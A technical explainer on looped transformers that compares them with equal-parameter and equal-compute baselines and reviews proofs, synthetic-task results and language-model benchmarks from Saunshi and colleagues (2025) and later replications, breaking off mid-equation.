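# Reasoning with latent thoughts: looped transformers that rival deeper models

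## What a looped transformer is and how it is compared with an ordinary one

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, is a neural network that sends its input through the same few layers several times. An ordinary transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, sends the input once through a longer stack of layers, each with its own weights. The looped design dates from 2018, but interest in it now centers on reasoning, because a model that loops can work longer on a problem without writing out its work. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) reported that small looped models nearly match ordinary models several times their size on many reasoning tasks. The design reached the general press in September 2026, when *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026)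 covered the reports about Astra and the worry that they point toward models with opaque reasoning.

### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each input token into a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 2,048 in the language models that Saunshi and colleagues trained. The model then does arithmetic on these lists, mostly multiplying them by large tables of other numbers, which are called its parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model predicts real text well, and after training they stay fixed.

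A layer is one round of this arithmetic, done in two halves. The first half, attention, lets each token's list draw on the tokens before it. Three tables of weights turn every list into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, then averages the corresponding values, giving more weight to better matches. A fourth table converts the average into a form the model can add to the token's list. The second half, the feed-forward network, processes each list separately. One table expands it from 2,048 numbers to 5,120, a rule sets the negative ones to zero, and another table shrinks it back to 2,048. The model adds this result to the existing list too, so a layer revises the list it receives rather than replacing it.

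A forward pass is one complete trip, from tokens at the bottom to probabilities at the top. During training, or when the model takes in a prompt, the computer can handle all the tokens in a layer at once. The layers themselves have to take turns, since the second works on what the first puts out. So the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. Take a text that gives a = 3, b = a and c = b, and then asks for c. A network may need one layer to bring the 3 over to b and a later one to bring it from b to c. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, put the limit in general terms: if a task truly requires handling the input's elements one after another, then for any fixed number of layers some input is long enough to defeat the model. (Whether a given task truly requires this is often hard to tell, and some that look sequential have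 shortcuts.)

The standard score for a language model is its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that in fact came i-th, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also test trained models on downstream tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or solving arithmetic word problems, and count the correct answers. The two scores usually improve together, though not necessarily at the same rate.

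To write more than one token, a model adds the token it has chosen to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each extra token gives it another pass through the layers, with the earlier steps available to read. Chain of thought and looping are both ways around the limit on depth, but looping works within a single forward pass.

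### One block, applied several times

Let f stand for a block of k layers, a function that takes in one list of numbers per token and gives back lists of the same size. Because input and output have the same shape, the output can go straight back in. Saunshi and colleagues write the looped version as

f^(L) = f ∘ f ∘ … ∘ f (L times),

where ∘ means that one function acts on the result of the other. The embedding comes once, before the first pass, and the step that produces probabilities comes once, after the last. In between, the model picks no token and writes nothing. Whatever it has worked out by the end of one pass exists only as numbers in the lists that enter the next, and an intermediate result of this kind is a latent thought.

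The notation k⊗L means a block of k distinct layers applied L times. An ordinary k-layer model is k⊗1. A 4⊗6 model has four distinct layers and applies them six times, so each token passes through 24 layers. That total, k times L, is the model's effective depth.

The model can do something different on each of its six passes, even though the weights stay the same, because what a layer does also depends on the lists it receives, and those change from pass to pass. Similarly, a person who keeps following the same instruction, "look up the next clue", ends up in a different place each time. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) starts from the premise that weight sharing alone does not determine which operation a given loop performs.

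Saunshi and colleagues mostly used this plain form, with the whole stack inside the loop and L fixed in advance. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares two other designs. Ouro, the model family introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), runs its whole 48-layer stack four times. Huginn runs two layers once, loops a four-layer core, and then runs two final layers once. With 16 loops, its effective depth is 68, and the user can change the number of loops after training. Saunshi and colleagues also tried a similar design, which they called middle looping, where the first four layers run once, the next four run four times, and the last four run once. This model stores 12 layers and runs 24.

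### Two baselines, because one will not do

An ordinary transformer does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it processes, so its compute grows with its size. Looping adds compute without adding weights. A 4⊗6 model, which runs 4 layers 6 times, is about the size of an ordinary 4-layer model of the same width but uses about as much compute as a 24-layer one, so a fair comparison needs both ordinary models.

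A looped model k⊗L, which runs k layers L times, is compared with two ordinary models. The equal-parameter baseline, k⊗1, has the same number of distinct weights but runs through them only once. The equal-compute baseline, kL⊗1, has the same depth and uses the same compute as the looped model, but has separate weights in every layer. For 4⊗6, the baselines are ordinary models with 4 and 24 layers.

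With the paper's dimensions, each layer has about 38 million weights. The four attention tables hold 4 × 2048² weights, or about 17 million, and the two feed-forward tables hold 2 × 2048 × 5120, or about 21 million.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Weights in the layers | Multiplications by those weights, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⊗1 (equal parameters) | 4 | 4 | 0.15 billion | 0.15 billion |
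| 4⊗6 (looped) | 4 | 24 | 0.15 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 24⊗1 (equal compute) | 24 | 24 | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |

Looping saves parameters but not computation. The 4⊗6 model needs a sixth as much storage for its layers as the 24-layer model, but takes as much computation to run.

The count is approximate. Saunshi and colleagues give the 24-layer model 1 billion parameters in the main text and 1.5 billion in an appendix. The table leaves out the embedding and assumes the plain feed-forward network, with two tables of weights, that they define for their proofs. Many language models have a third, "gating" table. If theirs did too, each layer would hold another 10 million weights, and the 24 layers would hold about 1.2 billion in total. The ratio between the two models' layer weights would still be six to one. The ratio for the whole models would be smaller, because both need an embedding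 of the same size. The paper's claim of "L times" fewer parameters is therefore best read as applying to the layers.

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a variant of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, in which all layers share one set of weights. The "large" versions of both have 24 layers and the same width, but BERT has 334 million parameters and ALBERT has 18 million. A more compact embedding accounts for perhaps 27 million of the difference, and sharing accounts for nearly all the rest. ALBERT-large also trained about 1.7 times faster. Much of that speedup probably comes from less communication rather than less computation, because chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates for every weight, and fewer weights leave less data to exchange. The largest ALBERT has about 70% of BERT-large's parameters and beats it on several benchmarks, but its layers are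 four times as wide and it trained about three times more slowly.

Memory during training does not shrink in proportion to the number of weights. The standard training method stores the intermediate results of each pass to work out how to change the weights, so the memory needed for these results grows with the number of passes, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes.

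If 4⊗6 beats 4⊗1, then running the same weights more often helped, although the looped model also used six times the computation. The comparison with 24⊗1 is more revealing, because a 24-layer model could copy the looped model exactly by giving its six blocks of four layers identical weights, and it can also express solutions the looped model can't. If the looped model still scores higher on some task, the 24-layer model could have expressed the better solution, but training did not find it. This would reflect an inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn some kinds of solution rather than others because of the architecture or the training method.

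Saunshi and colleagues trained all their language models on the same tokens in the same order and changed only the number of layers and loops. They tuned the peak learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments to the weights are, on the ordinary 24-layer model. This probably favored that baseline, if it favored any model.

### Before 2025

Researchers arrived at looping several times, for different reasons. Dehghani and colleagues wanted a transformer that could repeat a step as often as a problem required, and their Universal Transformer could stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones. With a fixed number of steps, it is an ordinary transformer whose layers all share their weights. Lan and colleagues wanted to save memory. In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun studied what happens when the repetition continues indefinitely. In their networks, the lists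 of numbers tended to settle at a fixed point, a state z* that another pass leaves unchanged, so that z* = f(z*, x) for input x. They solved for that point directly, without stepping through the layers, and cut training memory by up to 88%. Looping does not always lead to a fixed point; Lan and colleagues found that ALBERT's lists kept oscillating. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes how the motive for looping has shifted from parameter efficiency and adaptive computation to latent reasoning, the subject of the 2025 paper.

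### What the 2025 paper added

Saunshi and colleagues describe their work as the first study of looped models "in the context of reasoning", and say most earlier work on looping measured perplexity rather than performance on downstream reasoning tasks. This slightly overstates the gap in earlier work. Dehghani and colleagues had tested the Universal Transformer on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that require combining facts from a short story. With 10,000 training examples and separate training for each task, its average error was 0.23%, against 15.2% for an ordinary transformer. They also tested it on adding long numbers and predicting the output of small computer programs. ALBERT was also evaluated on downstream benchmarks, including reading comprehension.

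The new contribution is narrower but still substantial. Saunshi and colleagues trained general-purpose language models at a scale of about a billion parameters, compared each looped model with both baselines, and tested whether its reasoning scores were better than its perplexity would predict. The main argument against looped language models had been that sharing weights gives them worse perplexity than ordinary models of the same depth. That argument is much weaker if reasoning suffers less than perplexity does.

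The paper makes four claims:

1. Many reasoning problems need depth but not many parameters, so looped models can solve them.
2. Looped language models have an inductive bias toward reasoning, even though their perplexity and their memory for facts are worse than those of the equal-compute baseline.
3. Looped models generate latent thoughts and can, in theory, simulate chain-of-thought reasoning.
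4. An ordinary model can acquire the same bias if training pushes successive blocks of its layers toward similar weights without forcing them to be identical.

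## Does reasoning need depth or parameters? Artificial tasks and proofs

The claim that many reasoning problems need depth but not many parameters is easiest to check on program-generated problems. Researchers can control how many steps each problem takes, and there are too many possible problems for a model to memorize the answers. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three such tasks and supported the results with proofs about what a single looped layer can compute.

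### Sums, hops and school math

In the addition task, the model reads a string such as "207 + 051 + 640 =" and has to write the sum without intermediate steps. Training problems had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 three-digit numbers, and the tests also included 24, which was not used in training. An ordinary 12-layer model got every sum of 32 numbers right. A single layer got none right when run once and 99.6% right when run 12 times. With a width of 256, that layer has fewer than 800,000 weights. An ordinary three-layer model, which has more weights than the looped layer but less depth, got only 60.7% right.

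The p-hop task, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky introduced in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), asks the model to follow a trail backward through a string of letters. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter right after it. The model starts at the last letter, makes p hops and reports the letter where it lands. Here is a short instance with p = 4:

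| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | d | b | c | d | b | c | a | b | d | a |

The first hop starts at position 10, an a. The most recent earlier a is at position 7, so the hop lands on the next position, 8, which is a b. The most recent earlier b is at position 5, so the second hop lands on position 6, a c. The c at position 3 then leads to position 4, a d, and the d at position 1 leads to position 2, a b, which is the answer. Since each hop depends on where the last one landed, the task seems to need p steps in a row. Saunshi and colleagues used strings of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with 16 or 32 hops.

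The third task, i-GSM, is modeled on grade-school math problems, but without the words. A problem is a list of assignments, such as a := 4, b := a + a and c := a + b, and a question about one of the variables. All arithmetic is modulo 7, so only the remainder after division by 7 is kept. In this example, b is 1 and c is 5. The assignments come in scrambled order, and the model has to work out which depend on which.

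| Accuracy (%) | Addition, 32 numbers | p-hop, 32 hops | i-GSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 0 | 25 | 14 |
| One layer, run once | 0.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 |
| One layer, looped | 99.6 (1⊗12) | 99.5 (1⊗6) | 73.2 (1⊗8) |
| Two layers, run once | 38.8 | 59.4 | 54.0 |
| Two layers, looped | 99.5 (2⊗6) | 99.8 (2⊗3) | 73.6 (2⊗4) |
| Ordinary model of the same effective depth | 100.0 (12⊗1) | 99.6 (6⊗1) | 73.2 (8⊗1) |

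On all three tasks, one looped layer came within half a point of an ordinary model with 6 to 12 times as many layer weights. This is good evidence that these tasks need depth much more than parameters.

The addition figures are the best of three training runs from different random starting weights. Saunshi and colleagues chose the best run because they wanted to know what the models can express. The figures therefore show what a looped model can achieve, but not how reliably training achieves it.

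The i-GSM result is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary four-layer model already scored 71.3%. Doubling its depth to eight layers added only about two points, and looping the four layers twice added 0.3. The comparisons at lower depth are more informative. One layer run four times scored 69.9%, close to the score of the ordinary four-layer model, which has four times the layer weights. But every model, looped or not, failed on more than a quarter of the problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether those problems need more depth, more parameters or better training.

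The p-hop task may also be easier than it seems. A single layer, applied once, scored 49%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, and an ordinary three-layer model scored 97.2% on 16 hops. The program that builds the strings may leave clues that let a model skip some of the hops.

### How one layer can be enough

Adding a list of numbers is a special case of composing the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule, ∘, that combines any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity e, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The result can depend on the order of the elements but not on where the brackets go, since (a ∘ b) ∘ c always equals a ∘ (b ∘ c).

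Because the brackets can go anywhere, a network can combine many pairs at once. In Theorem 5.1, Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer can compose n elements of any finite group in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops, which is log₂ n rounded up. On each loop, position i looks up the elements at positions 2i − n − 1 and 2i − n and replaces its own element with their product. Any address below 1 counts as position 0, which holds e. With eight elements, position 8 combines the elements at positions 7 and 8, position 7 combines those at 5 and 6, and so on:

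| | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | g₅ | g₆ | g₇ | g₈ |
| After loop 1 | g₁g₂ | g₃g₄ | g₅g₆ | g₇g₈ |
| After loop 2 | e | e | g₁g₂g₃g₄ | g₅g₆g₇g₈ |
| After loop 3 | e | e | e | g₁g₂…g₈ |

Positions 1 to 4 start with g₁ to g₄ and hold e from the first loop onward. Each loop halves the number of elements left to combine, so a thousand elements take ten loops.

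A transformer can do this with two attention heads, which are attention steps that run side by side. They fetch the two elements, and the feed-forward network then looks up their product. The network has one neuron (one entry in its expanded list) for every ordered pair of elements, and only the neuron for the fetched pair becomes active. The 120 reorderings therefore need 14,400 neurons. Every loop reuses the same lookup table, so the layer stores it only once. But the addresses depend on n, so the theorem gives a separate model for each input length.

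The trained adder must work some other way. Sums of 32 three-digit numbers go up to 31,968, so a lookup table for pairs of such sums would need about a billion neurons, but the trained layer had only 1,024. The proof shows that addition can be done with little depth, but not how the trained model does it.

A similar trick works for p-hop. In the ten-letter example, the model can find the single hop from every position at the same time, so that 10 leads to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 4 and 4 to 2. It then looks up where position 8 leads, which gives a two-hop jump from 10 to 6, and in the same step finds a two-hop jump from 6 to 2. One more lookup joins these into a four-hop jump from 10 to 2. Because the jumps double in length each time, Sanford and colleagues could prove that an ordinary transformer needs only ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 layers (log₂ p rounded down, plus two). They also showed that for models of limited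 width the depth has to grow in proportion to log p, provided a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds.

Their network has at most three distinct layers, some of which it repeats. Theorem 5.2 gives a general way to turn such a network into a loop. Suppose an ordinary transformer has L layers, of which only R are distinct. Saunshi and colleagues put the R distinct layers side by side in one wide layer and run it L times. They then need a way to switch on the right part at the right time:

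1. Each token's list gets a depth counter, which goes up by one on every loop.
2. From the counter, the feed-forward network works out which of the R parts should be active, and sets R switches in the list accordingly.
3. In the feed-forward networks of the inactive parts, the switches add a large negative number to each neuron's input. The rule that sets negative numbers to zero then silences the neuron.
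4. The attention heads of the inactive parts put all their weight on a dummy token at the start of the text. Its value is zero, so these heads add nothing.

How much this saves depends on R, because the wide layer holds roughly as many weights as R ordinary layers. If L is 24 and R is 3, the loop stores about 3 layers' worth of weights, compared with 24 for an ordinary model with separate weights. If all 24 layers are distinct, the wide layer is about as big as the whole stack and the loop saves nothing. The loop also wastes computation, because every pass runs the inactive parts too. It runs about L × R layers' worth in total, or 72 for R = 3 and 576 for R = 24. So the theorem shows that a small looped model can solve any problem that has a solution with few distinct layers, but not that reasoning in general needs few parameters.

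For p-hop, R is at most 3, so one layer with at most three attention heads can solve the problem in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops (Corollary 5.3). For 32 hops, that is seven loops. The trained model scored 99.5% with six, which is consistent with the corollary because it gives a number of loops that is always enough for exact answers, even in a very narrow network.

### What logarithmic depth makes possible

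Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved similar results for broader classes of problems, and with the same weights for inputs of every length. One class is recognizing regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize as it reads from left to right. Tracking five objects through a long series of swaps is one such problem. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can recognize any regular language by running a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times on an input of n symbols, followed by nine final layers.

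They proved the same for graph connectivity, which asks whether a path links two given points in a network. Each loop again doubles the maximum length of the paths the model can detect, to 2 links, then 4, 8 and 16. The construction needs only 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, but it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which would be a billion tokens for a graph of 1,000 points.

Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either kind of problem for inputs of every length. To make up for fixed depth, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n. Chain of thought would not be enough either if the number of written steps grew only in proportion to log n. This comparison counts steps rather than computation, since a loop updates all n positions while a chain-of-thought step adds just one. Under another standard conjecture,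 logarithmic depth is not enough for problems such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, which seem to be inherently sequential.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track state in A₅, a group of 60 reorderings of five objects. They measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate, and took the best run for each size. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, but doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven elements to the sequence. In this case, training found solutions with about the depth the theory predicts, though the experiment supports depth in general rather than looping in particular.

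### What trained loops compute

A proof that some set of weights solves a problem doesn't mean that training will find those weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers on group composition, the problem of Theorem 5.1, but asked for the running product at every position. This version can also be solved in about log₂ n loops, but the trained models did not use that method. Their correct answers spread from left to right at a steady pace, which depended on the number of loops during training. On a group of 24 elements, models with as many loops as inputs advanced one position per loop, those with half as many loops advanced two, and those with a quarter as many advanced four. Training seems to produce the slowest pace that still finishes in time. When the number of loops grew only with log n, models still kept a steady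 pace of about two positions per loop and fell short on longer inputs.

To check that the models worked this way, Zhang and colleagues altered the internal state at one position partway through a run. The resulting errors spread only to later positions that did not yet have their answers.

The size of the group also mattered. Small models learned to combine two elements of A₅ within about 4,000 training steps, but after 40,000 steps they still hadn't learned to do this for the group of all 120 reorderings of five items. This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, whose lookup table needs four times as many entries for the larger group. Teaching models to combine pairs before giving them longer sequences solved the problem in all ten runs. So a task that needs little depth can still require a model to store a lot.

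Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared looped and ordinary models on permutation traversal. The model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then has to name the node up to 15 hops from a given start. A 4⊗8 model solved the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model with eight times the parameters failed in all five. Much of this gap depends on the learning rate. At about a third of the original rate, the looped model again succeeded in all five runs and the ordinary one in four. At a tenth, each succeeded only once. So the ordinary model can represent and learn a solution, but it learns one over a narrower range of training settings. The looped models also started with some of their weights at zero, unlike the ordinary ones, so weight sharing may not account for the whole difference.

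Sesodia and colleagues then used three tests to look for the intermediate nodes inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each node of the walk from the model's internal state after every layer. They stopped the loop early and applied the model's output step to see which node it would have output. They also copied the internal state from one run into the middle of another run on the same cycle with a different start node.

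The probes showed that the 4⊗8 model made roughly one hop per loop on eight-hop problems. A model with only four loops made several hops in each, while one with 16 loops mostly made one hop at a time and finished early. By contrast, in a typical run of the ordinary 32-layer model at the lower learning rate on four-hop problems, the probes could read no node beyond the start for the first 25 layers, and then all of them appeared within about five layers. When Sesodia and colleagues copied the state from another run into the looped model, it went on to give the answer to that run's problem. In two of three models, this happened every time they copied the state after the second loop.

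That is fairly strong evidence that the looped model uses these internal states, but the evidence that it simply walks from node to node is weaker. If the model stored only its current node, it should have continued the walk along the new links when the two runs had different cycles, but it almost never did. Reading the nodes with the model's own output step revealed the full sequence in only one training run for each number of loops. One 16-loop model answered 99% of eight-hop problems correctly, although the probes could not find most of the nodes in between.

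The amount of work per loop can also vary. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* describes a two-layer block, trained on a similar task, that advanced mostly one node per loop on some walks and two on others. With the weights frozen, changing only the numbers that entered one additional loop could make that loop move either one node or two, with at least 98% accuracy in both cases.

The looped model that handles 32 hops in the p-hop task is one layer run six times. It has only six attention steps, so it can't follow the hops one by one. It must either combine jumps that different positions have found in parallel, as in the proof, or exploit regularities in the strings. Sanford and colleagues found the doubling method in ordinary transformers trained on up to 16 hops, where each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. Saunshi and colleagues measured only the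 accuracy of their looped models on this task, so we don't know which method those models learned.

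## Better reasoning than perplexity predicts: the inductive bias in language models

A model trained on ordinary text must both store facts and carry out reasoning steps, and Saunshi and colleagues claim that looping helps mainly with the steps. Specifically, they claim that if a looped model and an ordinary one have equal perplexity, meaning they predict unseen text equally well, the looped one tends to score higher on tasks that require reasoning but about the same on tasks that require recalling facts.

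To test this, Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They also trained looped models with 4, 6, 8 and 12 distinct layers, all with an effective depth of 24, and ordinary models with 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers. They then ran every model on 19 tasks in four groups:

- Closed-book questions (4 tasks) ask for facts and give the model no text to consult, so they mostly test recall.
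- Open-book questions (5 tasks) come with a passage that contains the answer.
- Math word problems (6 tasks) put elementary arithmetic into words.
- "Reasoning primitives" (4 tasks) list assignments such as x = 4 and y = 7, then ask for the value of one variable.

### How much of the gap looping closes

For each group, Saunshi and colleagues calculated how far looping moves a model from the score of its equal-parameter baseline toward that of its equal-compute baseline:

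% Gap = (looped − equal-parameter) / (equal-compute − equal-parameter).

At 0%, looping gives no improvement, and at 100% the looped model matches the 24-layer one. The looped 12⊗2 model has a perplexity of 7.90, compared with 8.16 for the ordinary 12-layer model and 7.40 for the 24-layer model, so looping closes 0.26 of the 0.76 gap, or 34%.

| | 12⊗1 | 12⊗2 | 24⊗1 | % Gap, 12⊗2 | % Gap, 8⊗3 | % Gap, 6⊗4 | % Gap, 4⊗6 |
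|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 48 |
| Closed-book questions | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 37 | 44 | 58 | 52 |
| Open-book questions | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 61 |
| Math word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 282 | 92 | 104 | 77 |
| Reasoning primitives | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 131 | 153 | 136 | 133 |

The 282% for math is the least reliable number in the table because it divides the looped model's 7.6-point gain by a gap of only 2.6 points between the two ordinary models. (These rounded scores give 292%, and the printed figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.) If the 24-layer model had scored one point higher, the result would have been about 210%; if it had scored one point lower, 475%. The 12⊗2 model's five-point lead over the 24-layer model, with half the layer weights, is more informative. For the smaller blocks, the ordinary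 models are 12 to 20 points apart, and looping closes 77% to 104% of the gap.

Even those figures are noisy. Saunshi and colleagues report only one result per model, and the ordinary six-layer model did slightly better at math than the eight-layer one, 17.7 against 17.1. Still, the order of the task groups is fairly consistent. Looping closes about as much of the gap in recall as in perplexity, somewhat more in reading comprehension, and most or all of it in math and the primitives.

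### Comparing models at equal perplexity

To compare models at equal perplexity, Saunshi and colleagues tested them every 20,000 training steps, starting at step 120,000 of 400,000. They plotted each score against the logarithm of perplexity and fitted a straight line for each model. On closed-book questions, the lines for 12⊗2 and 12⊗1 nearly coincide when extended. On open-book questions and math, the line for the looped model, 12⊗2, is higher.

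The final scores allow a similar comparison without fitted lines, because two looped models happen to have almost the same perplexity as a shallower ordinary one:

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12⊗1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 8⊗3 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 8⊗1 | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 4⊗6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

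In both pairs, recall is nearly equal and the looped model does better on everything else, which is consistent with the claim. But the looped models are also two or three times as deep, so depth alone might explain the difference, rather than shared weights. Ruling that out requires comparing two models with the same depth and perplexity.

### The same bias without a loop

Such a comparison first appeared in work on faster training. Gradual stacking starts with a shallow model and deepens it in stages by copying some of its layers. The copies start out identical to the originals but then train separately, so the finished model is an ordinary one whose layers don't share weights. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called MIDAS, which copies the middle block of layers instead of the last.

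For a billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, MIDAS was 24% faster than standard training and reached almost the same log perplexity (2.009 against 1.996). The MIDAS model scored higher on math word problems (29.0 against 23.5) but slightly lower on closed-book questions. At 8 billion parameters, the math scores were 43.1 with MIDAS and 34.9 with standard training. Copying the last block instead, on the same schedule, lowered the billion-parameter model's math score to 17.3. The copied blocks in the MIDAS models still had similar weights at the end of training, which led to the conjecture that these models reason better because they are nearly looped.

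The 2025 paper used this idea in two ways. One was middle looping, which repeats only the middle layers because the first and last seem to have special roles. Compared with 12⊗2, which has the same size and depth, middle looping improved perplexity from 7.90 to 7.81 and raised the closed-book question score from 9.3 to 11.0, close to the 24-layer model's 11.2. The score on the reasoning primitives rose from 51.2 to 56.5, but the math score fell from 34.3 to 28.3.

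The other was a regularizer, an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes. It applies to an ordinary 24-layer model and compares each layer with the one k places later. For one type of weight table, such as the tables that produce queries, with θₗ as the version in layer l, the term is

R = (1/(24 − k)) · Σ cos(θₗ, θₗ₊ₖ),

where the sum runs over all such pairs. The cosine is 1 when two tables point in the same direction, whatever their size, and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper gives the total as

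loss = prediction loss + λ · (average of R over all types of table).

As printed, this formula would do the opposite of what Saunshi and colleagues intend. Training lowers the loss, so with a positive λ it would lower the cosine similarities and push the layers apart. The sign before λ must be a minus. The trained weights confirm this, since corresponding layers ended with cosine similarities of about 0.98 or higher.

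With k = 4 and λ = 10, the regularized model had a perplexity of 7.38, against 7.40 without the regularizer. It scored 36.4 against 29.3 on math, and 57.2 against 47.5 on the primitives. Scores rose by 2.3 points on open-book questions and by 1.3 on closed-book questions. The two models have the same depth, number of weights and training data, and almost the same perplexity, so this is the best evidence in the paper that similarity between blocks matters, and not just depth. But it again rests on single runs, and a weaker setting, λ = 1, lowered the score on the primitives to 42.5. The regularizer also doesn't save memory, because the model still stores all 24 layers. It remains "an open question", in the paper's words, why similar blocks help reasoning.

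### What the tasks measure

The paper uses "reasoning" broadly, and its appendix shows which tasks improved. Half of the primitives need only a direct lookup, which the paper calls depth-0. Given x = 4, y = 7 and z = 2, the model has to report the value of y. The other half, depth-1, add one link. Given x = 4, y = 7, z = x and w = y, the model has to look up y to find the value of w.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct lookup | One link |
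|---|---|---|
| 4⊗1 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| 4⊗6 | 89.0 | 24.8 |
| 24⊗1 | 71.8 | 23.3 |
| 24⊗1, regularized (k = 4) | 87.5 | 26.9 |

Direct lookup accounts for more than 90% of the looped model's advantage over the 24-layer model. With one link, where the answer takes two steps, every model does poorly. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, rebuilt these tasks as multiple-choice questions and reported that random guessing would score 20%. If the original tasks are comparable, no model in the table does much better than guessing on the two-step questions.

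The math problems show the same pattern. On MultiArith, the set that requires several arithmetic steps, no ordinary or looped model reached 3%, and the best regularized ones got 3.5%. The gains came from easier sets, such as problems with a single operation, where 12⊗2 scored 50.2% and the 24-layer model 40.2%. The theory of depth would predict that looped models are better at long chains of steps, but these results show only that they are better at finding and using information in the prompt.

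They don't rule it out either, because scores this close to zero or to chance can't separate good models from bad ones. When Kapl and colleagues trained their models further on chained assignments, a middle-looped model scored above chance after 64 examples, while an ordinary model of the same depth was still near chance after 128.

### Replications and matched comparisons

Kapl and colleagues also repeated the main comparison with both baselines, using models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 400 billion tokens. The looped model (12⊗2) again did better on primitives, scoring 41.2 against 35.4 for 12 ordinary layers and 34.6 for 24. But the gain in math did not recur, and the looped model scored 3.3, below both the 12-layer model (5.4) and the 24-layer one (13.6).

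Its prediction loss was also worse than the 12-layer model's, unlike in the 2025 experiments. Kapl and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for looping, so those settings may have suited it poorly. But low scores alone do not explain the lack of a gain in math. When the last 15% of training included more and better math text, the middle-looped model rose to 27.0, the ordinary 24-layer model to 33.0, and a model grown by a variant of MIDAS to 35.5.

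Harder benchmarks give a more favorable picture. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained models that store 28 layers (730 million parameters) and run 112, along with ordinary models of 28 and 112 layers, all on 336 billion tokens. The % Gap formula, applied to their scores, gives:

| | 28 layers | 28 looped 4 times | Middle looping | 112 layers | % Gap, full loop | % Gap, middle loop |
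|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recall) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 24 | 25 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 74 | 94 |
| MATH500 (harder math) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 23 | 57 |

This supports the split between recall and reasoning on problems that do take several steps, at least for middle looping. With the full loop, the harder math benefited no more than recall did. No looped model in the table beat the 112-layer model. Middle looping was also the better design for math here, as it was for Kapl and colleagues, so 12⊗2's score of 34.3 in 2025 looks like an exception.

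Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what looping costs in perplexity. They trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20, in which a middle block ran once, twice, four or eight times. Models of the same width had nearly the same compute per token and saw about the same number of tokens, but the looped ones had fewer parameters. One equation fits all the runs:

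L = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−a) + B · D^(−b).

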